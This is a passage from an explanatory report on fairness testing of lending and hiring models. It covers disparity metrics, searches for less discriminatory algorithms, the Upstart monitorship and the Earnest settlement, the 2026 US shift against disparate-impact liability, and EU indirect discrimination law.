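The standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes are spread. If interest rates average 23.1% for Black applicants and 21% for white applicants, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the SMD is 2.1/6, or 0.35. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the SMD would be only 0.21, even though Black applicants would still pay 2.1 points more on average.

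Relman Colfax treated a statistically significant disparity as large enough to investigate if the SMD was above 0.30 or the impact ratio was below 0.90. It reported that many lenders use the same thresholds. It chose a stricter ratio than the EEOC's 0.80 because a lender can change an automated model and predict the effects much more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test.

The two thresholds are not equally strict, though, because the impact ratio depends on the cut-off and the SMD of the scores does not. If the groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread, with means 0.30 standard deviations apart, a lender that approves half of its white applicants has a ratio of 0.76 and fails, while one that approves 90% has a ratio of 0.93 and passes. A model's scores can therefore look acceptable when its approvals do not, as happened with Upstart's model in early 2021.

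Neither measure adjusts for credit history, which can look unfair to the lender because differences in credit history may explain the whole gap. But adjusting for it would assume that the lender has to use credit history exactly as it does now. The next step tests that assumption by checking whether another model could meet the lender's needs with a smaller gap.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

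The lender starts with its existing model, called the baseline. It trains many alternatives by dropping inputs, changing the training settings, or retraining with a different random seed. It measures each one's accuracy and disparity on applicants held back from training and plots one against the other. It discards the models that are too inaccurate and picks the one with the smallest disparity from the rest. It should then check that model on fresh data, because the best result out of a hundred models on any one dataset is probably due in part to chance.

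The choice can depend almost entirely on what counts as too inaccurate, as these invented results show:

| Model | Correct predictions | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 12 points |
| A | 84.0% | 9 points |
| B | 83.2% | 6 points |
| C | 81.0% | 2 points |

A lender unwilling to lose any accuracy picks A, one willing to lose one percentage point picks B, and one willing to lose three picks C.

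Models like A can exist because two models can both be 84% accurate but wrong about different applicants. Many models can predict about equally well but disagree about particular people, and sometimes about whole groups, which researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) infers from this that a model with a disparate impact nearly always has a less discriminatory alternative, and argues that firms should have to look for it.

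*The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports interviews with people who run lenders' testing programmes. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. Methods varied a lot between companies, which the interviewees put down partly to a lack of clear guidance from regulators. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists other tolerances. Some lenders accept any alternative within the baseline's margin of error, and some accept one that is less accurate than the current model as long as it beats an earlier version.

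A search based only on the approval gap could also make accuracy more uneven across groups, a problem called differential validity that Raghavan and Kim want firms to test for. In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that regulators have neglected this problem by concentrating on equal outcomes.

### How much a search can achieve

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines when a lender could correctly claim that no model as accurate as its own would be fairer. In an example with two groups of 500 applicants, 400 people in group A and 300 in group B would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those 700, so its approval rates would be 80% and 60%. Equalising the rates would take at least 100 mistakes, such as refusing 100 good borrowers from group A, so no rule with equal rates can be more than 90% accurate.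 But if the lender's model is 90% accurate or worse, some rule with equal rates is at least as accurate. The paper proves a general version, in which the lender can weight wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals differently, and concludes that the limit matters only at levels of accuracy that are often unrealistic. The proof relies on rules that use advance knowledge of who will repay, so it rebuts the lender's claim without showing how to build the fairer model.

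They also prove that deciding whether a fairer alternative exists is NP-complete, so no known efficient method works in every case. A lender with full information about its applicants could still efficiently find a model very close to the fairest one, so the problem's difficulty is a poor excuse for missing a large improvement.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) developed an exact search method for simple linear models. Laufer and colleagues describe it as reducing disparity on a fixed dataset while limiting both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. However, the fairest model for the past applicants in that dataset may not be the fairest for future ones. Black, Gillis and Hall warn that firms could exploit this by reporting improvements that exist only in the training data, a practice they call "D-hacking".

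A plaintiff with access to a lender's records can almost always build a model that beats the lender's on those records. Laufer and colleagues give the absurd example of a rule that approves only the people in the old data who repaid, and every applicant since the model went into use. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new, but no lender could use it. A complicated neural network might do something similar less obviously, and by the time of a trial there may be no unseen data to test it on. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to do better on future applicants, and to be wary if it is much more complex than the lender's model.

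Laufer and colleagues found modest gains in their own experiments. They trained 10,000 versions of each of several models on two public datasets. They then repeatedly drew samples of up to 100 versions, chose the one with the smallest gap in each sample, and tested it on separate data. On a dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000, the search reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1.7 points for logistic regression. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, it reduced the gap by about one point and slightly improved performance. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, it found no significant improvement. The search also often missed the model that turned out to be fairest on the test data. With random forests, it picked that model less than 40% of the time even on the larger dataset. Laufer and colleagues reasonably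 conclude that courts should not punish a lender merely for rejecting a model that later looks fairer.

Lenders also complain that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when to stop. The expected gain from training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. If 99 models have come from the same random process, the next has a 1% chance of being the best of the 100. If the smallest gap between groups so far is 5 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 5, so the expected gain is roughly 0.05 points or less. The actual rule uses a more cautious bound on the gain, which stays valid however often the lender checks it. The lender stops when the gain is no longer worth the cost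 of training another model.

Hays and colleagues trained many models on lending, employment and mortgage data. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 percentage points from one model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so 60 models cost less than a cent. But each model learned from a sample of at most 3,000 people, and credit companies often have hundreds of thousands or millions of records. With that much data, retrained models would probably differ less from each other, so retraining would narrow the gap less, and each model would cost more to train.

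*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a better alternative to a lender's model exists, for cases where the lender knows repayment outcomes only for people it approved. The test starts from the assumption that no alternative is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and better in at least one of these respects. A regulator with little data may fail to reject that assumption even when it is false, so passing the test would be weak evidence that the lender had no better alternative.

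### Upstart and the price of accuracy

The most detailed public account of a search concerns Upstart, whose model assesses applicants for loans that banks and investors fund. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders like Upstart charged people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this but changed how its model used education. It had grouped colleges by their incoming students' average admission-test scores, and now grouped them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as other colleges. In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax tested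 only the revised model, so its reports don't show how much these changes helped.

Upstart's model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or repay early. A pricing engine turns these predictions into an interest rate, and the applicant gets an offer if the rate is below a lender's maximum. Relman Colfax found that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021, while the ratios for the other groups it tested were not. The public reports do not give the exact ratio. The firm found no single input that was a close proxy for race, but it could not test whether combinations of inputs acted as proxies. Upstart blamed the disparity on "decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

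The monitor then searched for alternative models by trying many combinations of inputs and training settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two of these models in detail. Both raised approvals of Black applicants, and one of them, Model 4, brought every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90.

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
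|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (confidential scale) | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart collects a fee for each accepted loan, so it would have earned more from either model while its partners earned less. The profit estimates are uncertain because they are calculated as if the baseline's predictions were correct, and the monitor found that the baseline predicted too many defaults. Model 2 was also as good as the baseline at identifying borrowers who would default.

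To decide how much extra error was acceptable, the monitor estimated how uncertain the baseline's accuracy was. It divided past borrowers into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. From the variation in the results, it calculated that the average error had a 68% chance of falling within 10 points of Upstart's figure. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had been willing to use a model that might perform 10 points worse than expected, so it had little reason to object to an alternative within that range. Only Model 2 met this standard, not Model 4. Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended the method for future versions rather than Model 2.

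Upstart rejected that method because the company tests both models on the same groups of borrowers and checks whether one is consistently better. Suppose the baseline's errors on five groups are 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, and the alternative's are 105, 115, 125, 135 and 145. The baseline's average is uncertain by about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative, whose average is 5 points worse. Upstart would consider the alternative worse because its error is higher on all five groups.

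Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate. The monitor's range also depends, oddly, on how precisely Upstart measures the error rather than on what the error costs. With 15 test groups instead of five, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just qualify. But a model can be reliably worse without being worse by an amount that matters to the business. Upstart itself generally ignored improvements of less than one point because they did not justify the cost of updating its model. In one of the monitor's experiments, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same period as its training data was only 0.4 points worse on later loans. Some information from those later loans had been used to choose its inputs, so this result is suggestive at best.

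The law did not settle the matter. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which the CFPB replaced in 2026, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. That wording allowed Upstart to stress "as well" and the monitor to stress "reasonably". The monitor knew of no court decision on a comparable case.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. Upstart argued that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions it can, because investors would otherwise take their money elsewhere. The monitor replied that the baseline has been optimised for accuracy, so most alternatives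 will score at least slightly worse. It said that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. The monitor also had not checked whether Model 2 predicted risk much less accurately for some groups, although its criteria would have ruled out an alternative that introduced such a problem.

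### Earnest and the college default rate

Massachusetts banned a similar feature. *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest on 10 July 2025. The settlement agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the allegations and Earnest's denial of them. Earnest admits no violation in the agreement.

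Until September 2017, Earnest used the Cohort Default Rate in scoring people who wanted to refinance their student loans. This US Department of Education figure is the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could receive different scores because other people from their colleges had repaid at different rates. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in both approvals and loan terms. The agreement contains no approval rates or impact ratios, so readers cannot tell how large the disparity was or whether it would have passed the monitor's thresholds in the Upstart case.

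The refinancing model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights people had chosen by hand, although the attorney general presented this as a case about AI. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations, with no written policy on exceptions. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions, which is another instance of the problem of biased labels. It also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Another rule, in force until June 2023, automatically rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, which the state said risked discriminating by national origin.

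Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate, a separate ranking of colleges, and the immigration rule. It must test its models every year, keep records of their data and settings, and report to the attorney general. The agreement sets no limit on disparities and does not specify how much accuracy Earnest must give up to reduce them, so it does not resolve the question that divided Upstart and its monitor. A ban is easier to enforce, but it covers only the listed features. If other inputs act as substitutes for the default rate, only the annual tests would reveal it.

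## Is testing for unequal outcomes itself lawful, and who can still require it?

Massachusetts can make Earnest test its models every year, but some lawyers think that holding firms liable for unequal outcomes causes racial discrimination. They argue that a firm that may have to pay when too few Black applicants pass will make sure enough do, and that the easiest way is to decide by race, which the law forbids. The Justice Department adopted this argument in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office advises the executive branch on what the law means, and its opinion affects how firms may respond to an audit and which agencies will ask for one.

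### The New Haven firefighters

The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to decide which firefighters to promote to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, and all ten candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were white. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. A group of mostly white firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city for disparate treatment.

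The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The city had discarded the results because of the race of the top scorers, and an employer may do that only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratios were not enough, because they established only the first step of a disparate-impact case. The city would have been liable only if the exams were also unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally valid alternative, and the Court found no strong evidence of either.

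The ruling interpreted Title VII and did not decide whether disparate-impact liability is constitutional. In a concurrence that no other justice joined, Justice Scalia wrote that the Court had merely postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide that question. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race except in rare cases that survive the courts' most demanding review. Scalia argued that the government therefore can't make private employers discriminate either, and that a law penalising racial gaps pushes them to choose policies for their racial results. He allowed that disparate impact might survive as an "evidentiary tool" for exposing employers who hide deliberate discrimination.

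The Court returned to the problem in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit said that Texas gave out tax credits for low-income housing in a way that kept the city segregated. The Court held, again by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. But it warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone would raise "serious constitutional questions", because defendants might adopt racial quotas to protect themselves. It therefore said that defendants must have room to explain the valid interest behind a policy, and that plaintiffs must show that the policy caused the gap. A policy should lead to liability only if it is an "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier, a phrase from *Griggs*.

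### The Justice Department's three conditions

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII, as the EEOC interpreted it, was constitutional. The Office answered on 9 June that it was not.

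The Office relied heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting-rights case. In it, the Supreme Court read a statute against discriminatory results to impose liability only where the facts strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office wants courts to read Title VII in much the same way, so that a gap between groups would be evidence of hidden intent but not unlawful in itself. Under its reading, a plaintiff would have to meet three conditions.

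| | Title VII as the EEOC has applied it | The Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes the gap | The plaintiff must also rule out outside causes, and must have specific facts from the first court filing |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is related to the job, usually with a validation study | Any rational or helpful way of serving a valid purpose is enough, and common tests and requirements are presumed to qualify |
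| Alternative | The plaintiff needs one only if the employer proves business necessity | The plaintiff always needs one, and it must work equally well, including on cost |

The second condition is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, both of which Duke Power required. The Office replies that there was a serious risk that Duke Power meant to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. That may well be historically accurate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it accepted the finding that the company had no such intent.

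If the third condition had applied to lending, it would also have settled the dispute between Upstart and its monitor in Upstart's favor, because the monitor's fairer Model 2 would have cut the expected profit of banks and investors. Under the Office's reading, a plaintiff loses if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is even reasonably debatable, so only a fairer model that costs the firm nothing would clearly qualify.

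Such models often exist, so the conditions are easier to meet when challenging an algorithm than when challenging managers' judgement. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. A model is a single practice, as Kim and Eisler point out, and an investigator can rerun it with one input changed to see whether the gap changes. In the earlier example of the two neighbourhoods, an employer could blame the gap on the long bus ride from the South. A plaintiff could respond by removing neighbourhood from the model, or moving the cut-off, and measuring the remaining gap. Kim and Eisler think this advantage holds even if the doctrine's only purpose is to expose hidden intent.

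But the plaintiff needs the model and its data to do any of this. The Office wants facts about causation in the plaintiff's first filing, before a court would normally order the employer to hand anything over. Lack of information is already the main reason few suits against algorithms succeed, according to Kim and Eisler, and this requirement would make the problem worse.

### The reply, and what the opinion can change

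On 1 July 2026 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal to the Office's description of Title VII as a ban on acting from certain motives. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, summarises it. The former officials answer that since 1964 the statute has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not refer to motive. They object that the Office relies on Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and disregards the majority's solution, which let employers take race-based action only with strong evidence that they would otherwise be liable. They also consider *Callais*, a case about drawing electoral districts by race, a poor guide to employment law.

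In a separate response, Pauline Kim, who co-wrote the critique of the four-fifths rule discussed earlier, and Olatunde Johnson say they think the Office misdescribes how proof works in these cases, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Their objection matters because the constitutional argument depends on how much pressure employers are under to adopt quotas. An employer with a gap can defend itself by showing that its test measures something the job requires, so it is under less pressure than it would be if a gap led directly to liability.

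The Office thinks this defence is too expensive to relieve the pressure. By its count, the EEOC's Guidelines treat 34 items as essential just for documenting a criterion-related study, which compares test scores with job performance. The former officials reply that the Office has no evidence that employers actually decide by race. *Ricci* is one example, but New Haven lost, which suggests that existing law already deters the conduct the Office fears. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who drop features until the selection rates look acceptable, which is better evidence that liability changes what firms do. But those developers still apply the same model to everyone, and whether their practice amounts to deciding by race is the point in dispute.

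The opinion does not bind courts. Husch Blackwell notes that it neither amends Title VII nor overrides Supreme Court precedent, and Kim and Eisler add that a later administration can reverse it. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress also directed courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as it stood in law on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. The Office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. It can partly defend this because the passage it cites quotes a 1988 opinion by four justices, but a court would have to decide how much weight that opinion deserves.

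Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the Supreme Court will review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and that the decision could affect employment law.

### Measuring a gap, and acting on it

An auditor who calculates selection rates by race makes no decision about any applicant. The lender in the previous section could estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, store the estimates separately and never give them to the model. The Office of Legal Counsel does not call this unlawful. It accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, and those statistics require counting people by group.

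The Office does object to rules that push every employer to do the counting. The Guidelines require validation only if a test has an adverse impact, but an employer often can't know whether it does without checking. The Office concludes that the Guidelines inject race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice. The EEOC (2026) took this argument further in July, when it proposed to stop collecting routine reports on the race and sex of companies' employees. It said that forcing employers to classify their workers by race may itself be unconstitutional unless the government has a specific reason. It made an exception for records it requests while investigating a particular charge. The EEOC's argument is against compulsory reporting to the government, so it gives a private firm little reason to stop testing its own model.

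Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to alter the results of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. An employer that finds unequal outcomes therefore can't correct them by passing white applicants at 60 points and Black applicants at 55. The EEOC has also withdrawn guidelines that encouraged some voluntary affirmative action where an employer's own analysis found an actual or potential adverse impact. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. Two older Supreme Court decisions that allow limited affirmative-action plans still stand, as Husch Blackwell notes, but they would be a risky basis for adjusting a model.

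The hardest case is choosing between two models because one has a smaller racial gap. Suppose both are 84% accurate and each would pass 500 of 1,000 applicants. Both pass the same 460 people, and each passes 40 whom the other rejects. The first model's 40 are mostly white, and the second's are mostly Black. The firm picks the second model because its gap is smaller. It scores every applicant by the same rule, without using anyone's race, but race was the reason it chose that rule.

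This choice seems unlawful under the Office's position. The Office says that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and that the victims are the members of the group whose share falls. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Alito's nonbinding dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's admissions policy.

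The position is also hard to reconcile with the Office's own third condition, under which an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. If adopting that alternative because of the smaller gap were also illegal, the employer would break the law either way. Perhaps the Office would allow the switch once a plaintiff had proved that the alternative existed. But then a law meant to prevent discrimination would leave a firm that looked for a fairer model on its own initiative worse off than one that waited to be sued.

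*Ricci* offers a better distinction, between designing a test and discarding its results. The majority said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven went wrong by discarding the results after firefighters had studied for the exams and learned how they had done. A firm that compares models on old data before using any of them looks more like an employer designing a test. The 40 people whom only the first model would pass have lost nothing they were promised, and since the models are equally accurate, they have no better claim to the places than the 40 who replace them. Withdrawing a model because of whom it ranked highest, after it has been used on real applicants, would be much closer to what New Haven did.

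This argument comes from a case about written exams, and a court may not extend it to a developer who trains a thousand models and ranks them by the racial gap in their results. Choosing the fairer model is also harder to defend when it is less accurate, because the firm has then given up accuracy for the sake of the racial result. A firm worried about both kinds of lawsuit would do best to search for fairer models before deployment, choose among those that work equally well, and keep race out of the scoring.

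### Who can still ask for a test

The law changed most abruptly in lending. Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's rules have no longer recognised disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a car lender need not expect the Bureau's examiners to ask whether it searched for a less discriminatory model. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act itself allows such claims, so a borrower could still argue that it does. The lender would probably answer that the act protects firms that follow the Bureau's rules in good faith. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact suits because the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans and allows such suits under *Inclusive Communities*.

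The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Commission thinks such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

The EEOC has less power to change employment law than the CFPB had to change credit law. The EEOC (2026) says in its regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reports. Disparate impact would therefore remain in the statute even if the agency withdrew the Guidelines. In October 2026 it sent the White House a proposed final withdrawal of the main part, which covers how to validate a test, and it had apparently not published a final rule by early December. In July National Law Review listed the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirements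 as a separate and slower proposal. Auditors may miss those requirements more than the validation rules, because they make employers keep the records needed to analyse a selection procedure by race, sex and ethnicity.

According to the law firm NT Lakis (2026), the rule dropping the Guidelines for federal hiring took effect on 31 July, but agencies must still use procedures that are job-related and professionally developed.

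The workforce reports that the EEOC wants to end are less useful for testing models. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 for the proposal. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report each year how many men, women and members of each racial group they employ in broad job categories. The reports do not show who applied, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them. They can still suggest which employers deserve a closer look, such as a bank whose workforce differs greatly from those of similar banks in the same city.

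Job applicants can still sue under Title VII after filing a charge with the EEOC, as Derek Mobley did in his case against Workday. A worker who wins on disparate impact can get back pay and a court order but not compensatory or punitive damages, which limits the pressure on firms. The risk of a suit gives a firm a reason to test its model in advance, but because a private suit comes after the harm, no one can use it to require a test before a dispute begins.

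Employment lawyers mostly advise companies to keep testing. Experts in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) warn employers not to treat the federal retreat as permission to drop adverse-impact analysis or validation. National Law Review adds that employers should have their lawyers direct the analysis so that attorney-client privilege protects it. This is sensible advice for employers, but it means rejected applicants may never learn of a serious disparity that a test finds.

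States now have the most room to demand more, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, but most state laws give companies a reason to test but don't require it. California's rules on automated hiring decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and make any bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover lending, housing and jobs. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. Connecticut's employment-discrimination statute also supports disparate-impact claims.

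Colorado came closest to a general duty to test. Its 2024 AI act would have required companies to assess every year whether systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending risked discrimination. Legislators postponed the act, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law that focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining them. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027. New York City does require yearly audits of some hiring tools.

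If the Supreme Court accepted the Office's constitutional argument, state laws that penalise employers for racial gaps would face the same objection, because the guarantee of equal protection binds states as well as the federal government. The argument would be weaker against rules on sex discrimination, where courts apply a less demanding standard. The Office expressly left age discrimination out of its opinion because the Constitution gives much weaker protection against it.

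## How does EU law test the same practice without a fixed number?

*Griggs* influenced European law too. British politicians learned of the decision on a visit to the US and wrote its idea into the Sex Discrimination Act of 1975, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, adopted a similar rule in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. The Court held that if far more women than men worked part-time, the store was discriminating by sex unless it could justify the exclusion on grounds unrelated to sex. EU lawyers call this indirect discrimination. EU judges ask much the same question as US judges do in disparate-impact cases, but they have no official figure like four-fifths to start from.

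Kirat and colleagues note that the European cases are mostly about women's pay and part-time work, which US courts have left out of disparate impact, while the US cases are mostly about race in hiring and promotion. The Court of Justice has said relatively little about race, so anyone who audits a model for ethnic disparities in Europe has few precedents to follow.

### Which traits EU law protects in hiring and in credit

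Most EU equality law is in four directives. A directive sets a minimum that each member state has to write into its own law, and a state may protect more traits than the directive requires. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, explain which traits count in which fields:

| Directive | Protected characteristics | Hiring | Credit |
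|---|---|---|---|
| Race Equality Directive (2000/43) | Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Framework Equality Directive (2000/78) | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No |
| Directive on sex equality in goods and services (2004/113) | Sex | No | Yes |
| Directive on sex equality in employment (2006/54) | Sex | Yes | No |

A hiring model that marks down older applicants can therefore break EU law, while a credit model that does the same falls outside all four directives. The US list for credit is longer and includes age.

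The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, narrows the gap for consumer loans. It forbids lenders from discriminating on any ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, disability, religion, language and property. Lenders may still offer different terms for objective reasons.

In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice found that a claimant could not combine age and sexual orientation to establish discrimination if he could not prove it on either ground separately. A hiring model that rejected older women but treated older men and younger women normally might show only modest gaps by age and by sex, so an auditor who checked only those two gaps could miss most of the harm.

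### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and who has to prove what

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It resembles disparate treatment, but Weerts and colleagues point out that only the US claim requires intent to discriminate. A lender that enters applicants' sex into a scoring model discriminates directly even if it does so only because sex predicts default. It can't defend itself by showing that the prediction is accurate, because EU law allows direct discrimination only under a few specific exceptions.

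Using a feature that is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic also counts as direct discrimination. Pregnancy is the standard example for sex. Most proxies are less closely linked. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, a fifth of the applicants from the North belonged to group B, so a model that used neighbourhood would fall under indirect discrimination.

Indirect discrimination occurs when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. Intent doesn't matter here either. In *Kalliri* (2017), the Greek police required recruits of both sexes to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded most women, and the Court of Justice treated it as indirect discrimination.

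The claimant first has to present enough evidence for the court to presume discrimination, and the defendant then has to disprove it. Kirat and colleagues think this first step is easier in Europe than in the US, where a plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the gap. Their claim that EU law has no equivalent requirement seems too strong, since the definition refers to a provision, criterion or practice, but the Court has made allowances for claimants who cannot see how a system works. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell which criteria had lowered their pay. The Court held that once they showed lower average pay for women across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning would help a rejected applicant who knows that a model disadvantages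 women but not which of its thousand inputs is responsible.

To justify indirect discrimination, the defendant has to show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. Suppose the employer in the neighbourhood example wants staff who stay at least a year, which is a legitimate aim. In case 1, where people from the South quit because of the long bus ride, scoring applicants by neighbourhood is appropriate because it predicts who will stay. It may still be unnecessary if the employer could run a shuttle bus or ask each applicant how they would get to work.

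The necessity test serves the same purpose as the less discriminatory alternative test in US law, but the defendant bears the burden of proof. The employer has to persuade the court that no less harmful option, such as the shuttle bus, would have worked. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a strict test that the defendant must pass with evidence. A European lender in Upstart's position would have had to explain why it needed the baseline rather than the monitor's fairer Model 2. But the directives don't specify how much accuracy or profit a firm has to give up, so a court might have accepted the explanation.

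### Seymour-Smith and the size of the gap

The European Court of Justice gave its fullest guidance on statistics in a British case, *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999). Seymour-Smith lost her job after 15 months and wanted to claim unfair dismissal. Since 1985 the UK, then an EU member, had allowed such claims only from people who had worked for their employer for two years. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition.

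The Court heard three proposed tests for whether the gap was large enough. Seymour-Smith and a fellow claimant argued that anything more than a minimal difference should count if there were reliable figures for the whole workforce. The UK government wanted a marked difference. The European Commission suggested statistical significance, which would have brought EU law closer to US practice. The Court instead asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet the condition, and said that the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. It added that a smaller gap might be enough if it was "persistent and relatively constant" over a long period, and left the decision to the British courts.

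A US court would probably have found the gap easily large enough. The impact ratio of 0.89 passes the four-fifths rule, but the z-score would be about 4.3 for a sample of only 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and far higher for the British workforce of 18.7 million.

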